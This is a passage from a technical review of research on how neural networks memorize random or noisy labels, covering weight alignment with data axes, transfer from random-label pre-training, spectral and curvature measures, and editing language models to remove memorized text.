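Suppose the data's axes are the coordinate axes and the weight covariance is *B* = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], so the two weights each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. The inverse of *B* has 2/3 in both diagonal positions. Each axis contributes √(2 × 2/3) − 1, so the score is 2√(4/3) − 2, or about 0.31. Without the covariance, *B* would be [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and the score would be 0. A longer, thinner oval at the same tilt scores higher. For example, the score is 1.33 when the variances are 5 and the covariance is 4.

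The matrix [[2, 0], [0, 2]] describes a round cloud, which any pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well. Round clouds therefore count as aligned with all data, and isotropic weights have a score of 0 before training. A low score after training is meaningful only in comparison with the scores for other axes, so Maennel and colleagues also computed the score for randomly chosen axes. It was much higher than the score for the data's axes, so training had stretched the cloud of weights along the axes of the data.

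### How far the weights stretch

Since the axes are known in advance, what training adds is the amount of stretching along each one. Maennel and colleagues describe it with a transfer function,

*f*(*σ*ᵢ) = √(*v*ᵢᵀ*Σ*_w *v*ᵢ),

where *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of the data along axis *v*ᵢ and *Σ*_w is the covariance of the weights. The function gives the standard deviation of the weights along the same axis. Together with the data's axes, it determines the weight covariance completely.

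On artificial Gaussian data, *f* was a smooth curve that rose and then fell, so the weights varied most along axes where the data had medium variance. With other sizes of network and dataset, the curve only rose or only fell. On CIFAR-10, it had roughly the same shape but was less smooth. This was the case with both true and random labels, so the curve doesn't distinguish the two kinds of network either. Maennel and colleagues changed the images step by step from artificial to real, and traced most of the irregularity to correlations between neighboring patches.

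They explain informally why *f* rises and then falls. Along axes where the data vary more, gradients are larger, so the weights move further in the same number of steps and *f* rises. But the variance of a unit's summed input is Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ² *f*(*σ*ᵢ)², so an axis with large variances in both data and weights would dominate the sum. For 5 × 5 patches of CIFAR-10 images, the data variance is 12.3 along the first axis and 1.45 along the second, so even if the weights varied equally along both, the first would contribute more than eight times as much. They suggest that training counteracts this imbalance to make use of the other axes, so *f* falls again at the high end.

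Theory for a simpler model gives the same shape. A perceptron is a classifier that computes a single weighted sum of its inputs. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, derived formulas for perceptrons trained on random labels with a penalty *λ* on large weights, in the limit of many examples and many inputs. Their formula for the variance of the output is a sum over the data's axes. It implies that along an axis with data variance *s*, the variance of the weights is proportional to

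*s* / (*λ* + *cs*)²,

where *c* is the same for all axes. With *λ* = *c* = 1, this is 0.16 for *s* = 0.25, 0.25 for *s* = 1 and 0.16 again for *s* = 4. Along axes where the data hardly vary, large weights would cost more in penalties than they gain in fit. Along axes where the data vary a lot, small weights are enough. Without a penalty, the curve only falls. Maennel and colleagues used no penalty, but in linear models, stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as one. Whether this also explains the curve in deeper networks is unclear.

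Gerace and colleagues' main result is that, without a penalty, the lowest training loss a perceptron can reach on random labels does not depend on the covariance of the inputs. For the squared loss and *n* examples of *p* numbers each, this minimum is ½(1 − *p*/*n*) if *n* is larger than *p*, and zero otherwise. They proved the result for mixtures of Gaussian clouds, and it matched experiments on MNIST, pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10 after a fixed transformation of the images. The structure of the inputs thus affects which weights a perceptron learns but not how well it can fit the random labels. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) extended the formula for the squared loss to data with extreme outliers, including data with infinite variance.

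### Learning a second task

If fitting random labels teaches a network something about images, it should make later training on images easier. Maennel and colleagues tested this with VGG16, a deep convolutional network. They first pre-trained it on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then gave it a new output layer and trained it on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images. The pre-trained network fitted these faster than a network trained from scratch, whether their labels were true or random, but its final test accuracy on true labels was lower.

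Part of such a gain can come from the size of the weights, because training to classify tends to make them larger, and larger weights can speed up later training even if they contain no information about images. To remove this effect, Maennel and colleagues scaled each layer's weights back to their original overall size before the second task, and the network still learned faster than one trained from scratch.

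They then tested whether the covariance of the weights was responsible for the gain from pre-training. They pre-trained a small network with one convolutional layer on 10,000 images, measured the covariance of its filters, and drew new random filters from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters kept nothing else that the original filters had learned, but on 10,000 fresh images they gave nearly the whole gain.

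For deeper networks, Maennel and colleagues computed filters directly from the images, with no training on random labels. They used a network with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each. In each layer, the filters were the 16 axes along which that layer's inputs varied most, scaled by a curve similar to the measured *f*. The table shows accuracy on true labels after 100 and 1,000 training steps, depending on how many layers started with these filters or, for comparison, with filters from actual pre-training on random labels.

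| Training steps | Special filters | Accuracy on | No layers | First layer | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | computed | training images | 31% | 34% | 38% | 41% |
| | | test images | 31% | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| | pre-trained | training images | 31% | 37% | 39% | 41% |
| | | test images | 31% | 34% | 37% | 39% |
| 1,000 | computed | training images | 58% | 61% | 67% | 68% |
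| | | test images | 53% | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| | pre-trained | training images | 58% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
| | | test images | 53% | 51% | 53% | 57% |

After 100 steps, the computed filters were about as good as the pre-trained ones when used in all three layers. After 1,000 steps, test accuracy was still almost the same, but the pre-trained network was ten percentage points ahead on the training images. The pre-trained filters therefore contained something the computed ones lacked, which helped the network fit its training data but didn't help it generalize much. The choice of axes mattered more than the exact scaling. With the 16 axes of least variance, test accuracy after 100 steps was only 15%, half that of ordinary random filters.

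Across more than 3,000 trained models, pre-training on random labels usually made later training faster. But in one set of ImageNet experiments, only ResNet18 benefited. It was also the one architecture whose weights Maennel and colleagues had not scaled back, so its gains may come from larger weights.

### When pre-training does harm

Pre-training slowed VGG16 down on the second task when Maennel and colleagues used 50 random classes instead of five, slightly larger starting weights and a shorter pre-training phase. They traced the slowdown to units that stopped responding. During pre-training, units in the later layers responded to fewer and fewer images. When the task changed, the activity of these layers dropped abruptly and did not recover.

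The cause is the activation function, which turns negative sums into zero. A unit whose sum is negative for every image always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights don't change that output, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot make it active again. The network has to learn the second task with the remaining units. The loss of units is worst in the later layers, which fits other evidence that networks memorize random labels mainly there.

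If silent units cause the harm, a wider network should be less affected because it has more spare units. Maennel and colleagues tested small networks with 64, 128 and 1,024 units in the layer before the output, and greater width did reduce the harm. Pre-training thus has two opposing effects, since alignment speeds up learning on the second task and silent units slow it down.

### Does alignment explain the speedup?

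Two studies from 2026 show that alignment cannot be the whole explanation. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured how much time pre-training saves when the second task also has random labels. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and measured training time by the point at which training accuracy rose fastest. After about five epochs of pre-training, each further epoch saved about one epoch on the second task. This was roughly true even when the two tasks shared no images. The benefit disappeared when they drew new random labels after every epoch of pre-training.

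They also pre-trained the network on noise images, in which every pixel has an independent random color. These images vary equally in all directions, so they have no principal axes for the first layer to align with, and they look nothing like photographs. Yet pre-training on them still sped up memorization on CIFAR-10, and for some lengths of pre-training it saved more epochs than it took. Maennel and colleagues could not have seen this effect because they always drew the images for both tasks from the same collection.

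To find out which weights produced the benefit, Yu and Guth kept one part of the pre-trained network at a time and reset the rest. Keeping only the output layer gave a large benefit, but its weights had grown almost 24-fold, and the benefit vanished when they were scaled back. Maennel and colleagues had excluded this effect by replacing the output layer. Keeping only the convolutional layers also gave a benefit, and after pre-training on random labels, scaling back their weights hardly changed it. Resetting the covariance of these layers removed the benefit completely. Keeping only the covariance preserved part of the benefit, but that part stopped growing with longer pre-training. The covariance therefore matters, as Maennel and colleagues had claimed, but it accounts for only part of the convolutional layers' benefit. So far, this result comes from one architecture and one collection of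 images.

Larger weights can also speed up learning on their own. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a task whose inputs are lists of random plus and minus signs and whose label is the product of a few of those signs. Again, the inputs vary equally in all directions. Training first on a small set of randomly labeled examples made the network learn the real task faster, and it worked about as well as training first on true labels. They proved for a simplified network that this initial training enlarges the output layer's weights, which makes the gradients in the first layer larger, so the first layer learns faster when the real task begins.

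### Are the learned features useful?

Memorizing random labels can make a network's hidden layer less useful for the true task than no training at all. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST with random labels. A probe for the true digits did worse on this hidden layer than on the hidden layer of an untrained network with random weights, although the difference was smaller for very large networks.

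The result can be quite different if the network also trains on altered copies of each image, such as cropped or mirrored ones. Each copy keeps the original's random label, so the network has to learn which differences between pictures it can ignore. Learning this also helps with real classes, and Maennel and colleagues left such copies out because they provide a kind of supervision. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that networks trained on such copies fit the random labels completely and still learn features that work well on later tasks, although training takes much longer.

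*Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (Luo and Shen, 2026) uses random labels to adapt GPT-2, a language model, to images. The model is trained on images with random labels, and then a probe is fitted for the true classes. Luo and Shen report that the random-label stage raised the probe's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.1 on CIFAR-100 for a network with GPT-2's architecture but random starting weights. Starting from the language model's weights gave total gains of 19.6 and 21.3 points. The size of the CIFAR-100 gains is uncertain because the paper gives the accuracy without the random-label stage as 35.0% in one place and 17.4% in another.

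### Same labels, different networks

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that networks trained on the same random labels disagree on new images, although alignment might suggest that they end up much alike. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels, varying only the starting weights, and another 20 with the true labels. The random-label networks all came to agree on the training images. On the test images, they grew more confident during training but disagreed more with each other. The networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on the test images as well.

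This does not contradict the alignment result, which fixes only the covariance of the first-layer weights, averaged over many runs. Two networks can have the same covariance and completely different filters, just as two samples from the same distribution contain different points. The result also does not constrain the later layers.

Attri and Guth conclude that networks do not seem to rely on any built-in preference for certain solutions when they memorize arbitrary labels, but one of their comparisons suggests that this is too strong. They calculated how much 20 equally confident networks would disagree if each picked its answers independently. Networks trained on images of pure noise came close to this level of disagreement, but those trained on photographs with random labels stayed below it. Something about the photographs may have made the networks' answers slightly more alike.

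The networks also did not memorize each image separately, since they needed fewer epochs (passes through the dataset) to memorize the labels as the dataset grew. If each image were memorized separately, the number of epochs should not depend on how many other images there are. According to the curve that Attri and Guth fitted to their results, reaching 95% training accuracy on random labels takes nearly 60 epochs with 3,125 images but only about 36 with 50,000. With a constant batch size and learning rate, the number also fell for images of pure noise, so the images need not share any structure for this to happen. Each setting had only one run, and the cause is still unknown.

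## Do weight matrices and loss curvature look different after memorization?

The principal axes of the first-layer weights look much the same whether a network trains on true or random labels. But studies from 2024 to 2026 found differences in other layers and in other properties of the weights, such as how strongly they act along each axis and how fast the loss rises when they change. Some of these differences point in opposite directions.

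### Singular values and the random baseline

A layer's weights form a matrix *W* with one row for each unit and one column for each input. Every matrix stretches its input by fixed factors, called singular values, along several perpendicular directions, called singular vectors. A signal along a direction with a singular value of 3 comes out three times as strong, and the layer ignores any direction with a singular value of 0. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values.

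The singular values of a trained layer are hardly ever exactly zero, so researchers use the effective rank, which estimates how many of them matter. We divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get its share *p*ᵢ, then compute

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while the values 3 and 1 give 1.75. Some studies instead use the squares of the singular values, which are the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*. The shares of 3 and 1 then become 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank falls to 1.38. The normalized effective rank divides the effective rank by the number of values, so it is 1 when the layer is equally strong in all directions.

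Even an untrained layer, whose weights are independent random numbers, has unequal eigenvalues. Random-matrix theory predicts their range. If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns and its weights have variance *σ*², the nonzero eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*/*m* lie almost entirely between

*σ*²(1 − √(*n*/*m*))² and *σ*²(1 + √(*n*/*m*))².

Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of a large square random matrix range from 0 to 4*σ*². An eigenvalue well above the upper edge, called an outlier, is very unlikely to arise by chance, so it must come from training.

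### Outliers under random labels

*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, March 2026) compared fully connected networks trained on MNIST with true labels and with random ones. Both reached more than 99% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 98.3% with true labels and 9.9% with random ones. The table describes the input layer, which connects 784 pixels to 512 units.

| Measure | Before training | True labels | Random labels |
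|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above the random range | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail index | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Normalized effective rank | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Distance from the best-fitting random distribution | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The tail index describes the largest tenth of the eigenvalues. A lower index means that the very largest stand out further from the rest. In its standard form, an index of 2.1 means that about 23% of the eigenvalues above some high threshold are also above twice that threshold. With an index of 3.5, about 9% are.

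Loftus concludes that a generalizing network concentrates what it has learned in a few strong directions, while a memorizing network spreads it over many. This is plausible because ten classes can share a few directions, whereas random labels have nothing in common. The outliers and the tail index fit this account, but the effective rank does not, because it is lower with random labels, which means the overall strength of that layer is more concentrated.

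The difference persisted when Loftus compared the networks at the same training loss. However, networks with the same loss can have weights of different sizes, and random labels tend to produce larger weights. Loftus calculated the edge of the random range from the weights before training. Doubling every weight would quadruple every eigenvalue and push many past that edge without changing the pattern of the weights. Some of the 76% may therefore reflect larger weights. The tail index and effective rank don't have this problem, because they depend only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

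In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the order was reversed, and effective rank was higher with random labels, as expected from Loftus's explanation. The difference was clearest in a fully connected layer near the output, whose normalized effective rank fell from 0.985 to 0.691 with true labels but only from 0.984 to 0.933 with random ones. The layer's tail index was 2.1 with true labels and 6.1 with random ones.

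### The tail index as a noise detector

Loftus also trained the MNIST network at 21 levels of label noise, from no random labels to all random labels, and tried to predict test accuracy from several measures of the second layer's weights. For each measure, Loftus left out one noise level at a time and predicted its accuracy from the others. The score, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average accuracy. The tail index scored 0.984, effective rank 0.750, and the best measure of weight size 0.149.

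The tail index failed to predict test accuracy when all the labels were true and only the training settings varied. Across 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, it scored 0.167, slightly lower than the 0.219 for the overall size of the weights. Test accuracy on MNIST ranged only from 91.1% to 98.6%, which makes prediction harder, but the tail index also failed on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%. It can thus show how noisy the labels were, but not which of two networks trained on clean labels generalizes better.

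A detector calibrated on artificial noise also worked on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators. When about 9% of the labels were wrong, its estimate was off by 3%, but when about 40% were wrong, its estimate was 9% too low. Human mistakes follow patterns, such as confusing cats with dogs, while the calibration noise was uniform. The calibration also relied on the clean CIFAR-10 labels, and someone checking a dataset of unknown quality would not have a clean version.

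The choice of layer is another weakness. The best predictor was the tail index of a middle layer in the MNIST network, the tail index of a late layer in the convolutional network, and the effective rank of a middle layer in ResNet-18. Loftus says the best layer is where each network compresses its information most, but identified these layers by comparing their results.

### Inner layers and how they fit together

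*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis's 2026 thesis, reports that inner layers had a higher effective rank when networks were trained on random labels instead of true ones. The experiments first appeared in a 2024 paper. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, once with true labels and once with random labels. Both versions fitted their labels completely, but the middle layers had a much higher effective rank with random labels. VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, showed a similar but weaker difference, as did a speech-recognition network, although the latter could not fit all its random labels.

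Yunis also measured how well neighboring layers align. Each singular value of a layer's weight matrix has an input direction and an output direction. If one layer's strongest output direction matches the next layer's strongest input direction, a signal passes through both at full strength. Yunis averaged the absolute cosine of the angle between these directions over the ten strongest pairs. This differs from the alignment of first-layer weights with the input data.

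The middle layers of the fully connected network became aligned and stayed aligned when trained on true labels, but when trained on random labels they lost their initial alignment as training continued. However, losing alignment is not a reliable sign of memorization, because it can also happen when the training data are not random. Yunis also trained larger networks on ordinary tasks, including image generation and language modeling, and in several of them a weak alignment appeared early and then faded.

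### Why the effective ranks disagree

The two studies report opposite differences in effective rank. They also examined different layers, used different formulas and trained their networks differently.

The formula can matter a great deal. Suppose one matrix has a singular value of 20 and 99 singular values of 1, while another has 50 equal singular values and 50 that are almost zero. Calculated from the singular values, as in Yunis's work, the effective ranks are 72 and 50. Calculated from their squares, as in Loftus's work, they are 4 and 50. Squaring gives the one large value so much weight that the order reverses. (Yunis leaves out the final exponential, which does not affect the order.)

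But the formula cannot be the whole explanation, because Loftus used the same one throughout and found that random labels gave a lower effective rank in the input layer of the MNIST network and a higher one in a late layer of the convolutional network. Yunis's result concerns inner layers and agrees with the late-layer result. The simplest explanation is that the input layer behaves differently. It receives the pixels directly, and training on random labels stretches its weights along the principal axes of the images. Longer training might strengthen that stretching and so lower the effective rank. No experiment has tested this, and Loftus's two networks also differed in architecture and data. Applying both formulas to every layer of one network would help settle the question.

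Training settings also affect rank. Yunis found that stronger weight decay usually lowered the effective rank of networks for images, speech and text. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found the opposite in a small fully connected network that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Effective rank fell by 14.9% late in training without weight decay, but by only 0.5% with a weight decay of 0.1, though both networks began to generalize at nearly the same time. When they continued training networks that already generalized, using different optimizer settings, the effective rank of the first layer ended between 94.7 and 117.8 out of a possible 128. Two networks can therefore differ considerably in rank for reasons unrelated to memorization.

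Mehendale and Chopra also examined whether low rank causes generalization. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on the same addition task. All of them memorized the training examples within 250 steps, and most began to generalize thousands of steps later. In those that did, the effective rank of one weight matrix fell by about 60%, compared with 15–23% in those that only memorized. Six of the seven that only memorized had weaker weight decay, which may explain part of the difference. The timing is more informative, since the steepest fall came about 900 steps *after* test accuracy reached 95%. When they limited the rank of the layer that encodes the input numbers from the start of training, 15 of 20 networks failed to generalize. Low rank seems to follow generalization in these networks rather than cause it.

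### Gradients during memorization

Weight matrices show the accumulated result of training, while the gradients of single examples show what the network is still fitting. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) used these gradients to follow memorization under label noise as it happened.

For each image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights and biases. This gradient is the product of the errors in the predicted probabilities and the activations that enter the layer. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.9 for "cat", 0.05 for "dog" and 0.05 for "ship". If the photograph is labeled "cat", the errors are (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). If it is labeled "ship", they are (0.9, 0.05, −0.95). A false label that the network has not yet fitted therefore produces a large gradient, whose direction depends on which false label the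 image received.

Bathula and Joshi measured how many directions the gradients of individual images spread over. They subtracted the average gradient from each image's gradient, computed the covariance of the results, and took its effective rank, using the eigenvalues as the shares. This rank rose as the network began to memorize false labels, peaked, and fell once the network had fitted them. They call the rise Fisher rank inflation, after the Fisher information matrix, a closely related average of gradients.

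In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the peak effective rank increased with the share of false labels, from 28.9 with none to 62.7 with 20%, 79.0 with 40% and 97.1 with 60%. The rise is thus a sign of memorization in progress, but someone who measures only the finished network may miss it. Effective rank also peaked with true labels, so a rise alone does not prove that any labels are false.

To see which images caused the rise, Bathula and Joshi removed one image at a time from the calculation at the peak and recorded how much the effective rank fell. With half the labels false, about 95% of the 100 images that contributed most were mislabeled, compared with only 69% for a vision transformer. The result also held for human labeling errors in CIFAR-10N, where mislabeled images made up 40% of those measured but 94% of the top 100.

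To test whether difficult images in general raise the effective rank, Bathula and Joshi compared mislabeled images that the network had already memorized with correctly labeled images that still had a high loss. The memorized images raised the effective rank, while the high-loss images slightly lowered it on average. But high loss is only a rough sign that an image is difficult or unusual, and an unusual image that the network has already memorized would have a low loss. The comparison therefore doesn't show how naturally atypical examples affect the effective rank.

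The method is also not very good at detecting false labels in general. When it ranked all the images, a randomly chosen mislabeled image came above a randomly chosen correctly labeled one 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the network and dataset. Ranking images by their loss or the network's confidence worked better in some cases.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Researchers can also estimate curvature from gradients. From a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance *d* in some direction raises the loss by about half the curvature in that direction times *d*². A step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 if the curvature is 100, and by about 0.005 if it is 1. Directions with high curvature are called sharp, and those with low curvature are called flat.

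An earlier paper, *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024), measured the curvature of the loss around each training image, averaged it over training, and found that it was higher for images the networks had memorized more strongly. The paper measured how the loss curves as the image changes, but a similar intuition applies to changes in the weights. If a network relies on a precise arrangement of weights to recall one example, a small change to those weights can disrupt the recall and sharply increase the loss on that example.

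Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argued that the relationship between memorization and curvature reverses when we average over many examples. Suppose a network has 1,000 training examples. One direction in its weights supports a general rule, and the loss on every example has a curvature of 1 along it. A second direction stores the answer to a single example, whose loss has a curvature of 50 along it, while the losses on the other 999 examples have a curvature of 0. The average curvature is then 1 along the first direction but only 50/1,000, or 0.05, along the second. If this is how networks store memories, removing the directions that are flat on average should remove many memories at once, without our having to know which examples the network has memorized.

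### Splitting a matrix by curvature

Curvature is difficult to calculate in full because it requires a number for every pair of weights. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so a full description of its curvature needs a trillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues therefore used Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), a 2015 method that needs only two smaller matrices, each with a million entries in this example. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation to change the knowledge stored in language models without damaging their other abilities.

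K-FAC relies on the fact that the gradient for a single weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the gradient at its output. Let *a* be the list of activations entering a layer and *g* the list of gradients at its outputs. The method computes

*A* = average of *aa*ᵀ and *G* = average of *gg*ᵀ,

and approximates the curvature matrix by combining them, *F* ≈ *G* ⊗ *A*, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of *G* by every entry of *A*. These are covariances without subtracting the means. The approximation treats activations and gradients as if they varied independently. To compute the gradients, Merullo and colleagues drew labels from the model's own predictions, so they did not need the labels in the training data.

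They then found the principal axes of both matrices. Each axis *u*ᵢ of *G*, with eigenvalue *λ*ᵢ, forms a pair with each axis *v*ⱼ of *A*, with eigenvalue *μ*ⱼ. Every pair corresponds to one component of the weight matrix,

*C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ,

and the curvature along it is approximately *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ. All the components together add up to *W*.

To edit the matrix, they ranked the components by curvature and kept just enough of the sharpest to account for a chosen share of the total. Suppose *G* has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and *A* has eigenvalues 5 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1, which add up to 30. To keep at least 80% of the curvature, we keep the components with 20 and 5 and delete the other two. This ranks components by how much the loss changes along them, whereas singular values measure only how large they are in the weights.

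Before editing either model, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorized data activated different components. They ranked directions in the weights from flattest (lowest loss curvature) to sharpest (highest). In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, the flattest half of the directions was 23% more active on memorized text than on other text, while the sharpest tenth was 26% more active on other text. In the last layer of a vision transformer, the sharpest tenth was more than twice as active on correctly labeled images as on memorized ones. Singular vectors did not show such an orderly pattern in either model.

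### Removing memorized labels

The vision transformer provides the cleaner test because the experimenters chose what it would have to memorize: they trained it on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. They edited the fully connected layers in the first and last of its twelve blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature. In a comparison edit, they kept only the largest singular values in the same layers.

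| | Memorized labels still predicted | True labels predicted for those images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Singular-value edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The curvature edit removed nearly all the false answers, and for most of these images the network gave the true label instead. It also improved accuracy on images outside the training set. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) points to a parallel in theoretical work, where removing uninformative directions after a model has fitted noise can reduce its errors on new data. The edited network was still less accurate than the same architecture trained without false labels, which reached 77.2%.

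This is stronger evidence than a difference in rank, because the experimenters changed the weights and the memorized answers disappeared while general performance improved. The singular-value edit removed false labels as well as the curvature edit did, so the removal may come from deleting weak directions of any kind. However, the network classified images better after the curvature edit.

### Removing memorized text

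The language model, OLMo-2, memorized passages during ordinary training. Merullo and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training data, predicted the next 48 exactly. They edited fully connected layers in three neighboring blocks, keeping 60% of the curvature.

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a method from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024). BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to set to zero so that the loss rises on a list of memorized texts but stays low on other text. That paper found that removing individual weights suppressed memorized text much better than removing whole neurons, probably because targeting weights is more precise.

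The next table shows how much memorized text each model still recited exactly. Merullo and colleagues used neither the training passages nor the quotations to fit the methods. The quotations are well-known historical ones, and the model had to produce the last eight tokens of each. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about ordinary text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

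| Model | Edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | none | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| | curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| | singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| OLMo-2 1B | none | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| | curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| | singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

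BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those it was trained on but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit worked much better on the quotations. This fits the idea that many memories share the flat part of the weights, even if each uses its own directions there. In many places where the model had recited text, BalancedSubnet also made it produce nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over, while the curvature edit usually led to a plausible new continuation.

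In the larger 7B model, however, the singular-value edit did about as well as the curvature edit and had slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest singular values may happen to lie along the sharp directions, but they did not test this directly. The 7B results are better evidence for removing weak or little-used directions than for using curvature to choose them. In the 1B model, the curvature edit had a clear advantage on the quotations.

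### What else lies in the flat directions

The edit also damaged abilities that we do not normally call memorization. Across groups of tasks, the 7B model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions whose answers were in a supplied text. It kept only 74–86% on factual questions without such a text, and 66–74% on mathematics. The table gives accuracy on some of the individual tests.

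| Test | Before | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

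BalancedSubnet had a weaker effect on unseen quotations, but it also did much less harm to arithmetic and factual recall.

In one of the mathematics problems, the edit left the model's method intact but caused an error in the final sum. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

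Facts that come up often in training data survived the edit better than rare ones. Accuracy on a country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. The edited model also continued the opening of the US Constitution word for word. If many training texts use the same memory, its direction should affect the loss on many examples and so look sharp on average. The edit would then preserve the texts and facts that the model has seen most often.

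Arithmetic is harder to interpret. The model may have memorized individual sums, or it may have learned a general procedure that uses precise directions only when numbers appear. Both would look flat when curvature is averaged over all kinds of text. Merullo and colleagues leave the question open. Their experiment can't settle it, because flatness reflects how rarely the training data depend on a direction, regardless of whether that direction stores a single answer or a rule.

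The method also requires some knowledge of what a model has memorized. Calculating the curvature doesn't require this, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and which thresholds to use. The best layers were the first and last in the vision transformer but blocks 23 to 25 of 32 in OLMo-2 7B, so the best choice for one model does not carry over to another. Some of the memories may also survive the edit. When Merullo and colleagues altered the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited language model recited verbatim rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they expect that further training could bring back more.

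## In which layers does memorization take place?

Merullo and colleagues found that the best layers to edit differed between their two models. Researchers have long disagreed about whether memorization usually occurs in particular layers. In 2021, two studies of image classifiers located it in the last few layers, but in 2023, Maini and colleagues used some of the same methods and found no such concentration. Nearly all of these experiments use label noise.

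### Rewinding one layer

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced layer rewinding, a method that both sides of the dispute use. They saved a network's weights after every epoch. After training, they reset one layer's weights to an earlier state, kept the final weights in all other layers, and measured accuracy without further training. They call a layer critical if this ruins the network's accuracy and ambient if it makes little difference.

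In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical. Resetting any later layer to its initial random weights hardly affected accuracy, but giving it new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. The rest of the network had evidently adapted to the initial weights, even though they contained no information about the images. In VGG networks, which are simple stacks of convolutional layers, the critical layers were also near the input. In ResNets, where each block adds its output to its own input, they were spread throughout the network.

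These networks had learned true labels, so a critical layer does not necessarily memorize. A layer that is ambient on its own may still matter in combination with others. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset all the ambient layers of a 152-layer ResNet together, the network performed poorly, although resetting a different selection of about half its layers did little harm.

### The case for late layers

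*On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) studies how each layer groups the training images. Its main example is VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, with random labels on half of the images. Training ran for 1,000 epochs or until the network had fitted more than 99% of the labels.

They compared four groups of images. Unpermuted images kept their true labels in training, and permuted images received random ones. Restored images are the permuted images grouped by their true labels. If a photograph of a cat had the label "dog" in training, it counts as a dog among the permuted images and as a cat among the restored ones. Test images were not used in training and have their true labels. Since permuted and restored images are the same photographs with the same activations, comparing them shows whether a layer arranges images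 by their training labels or by what they depict.

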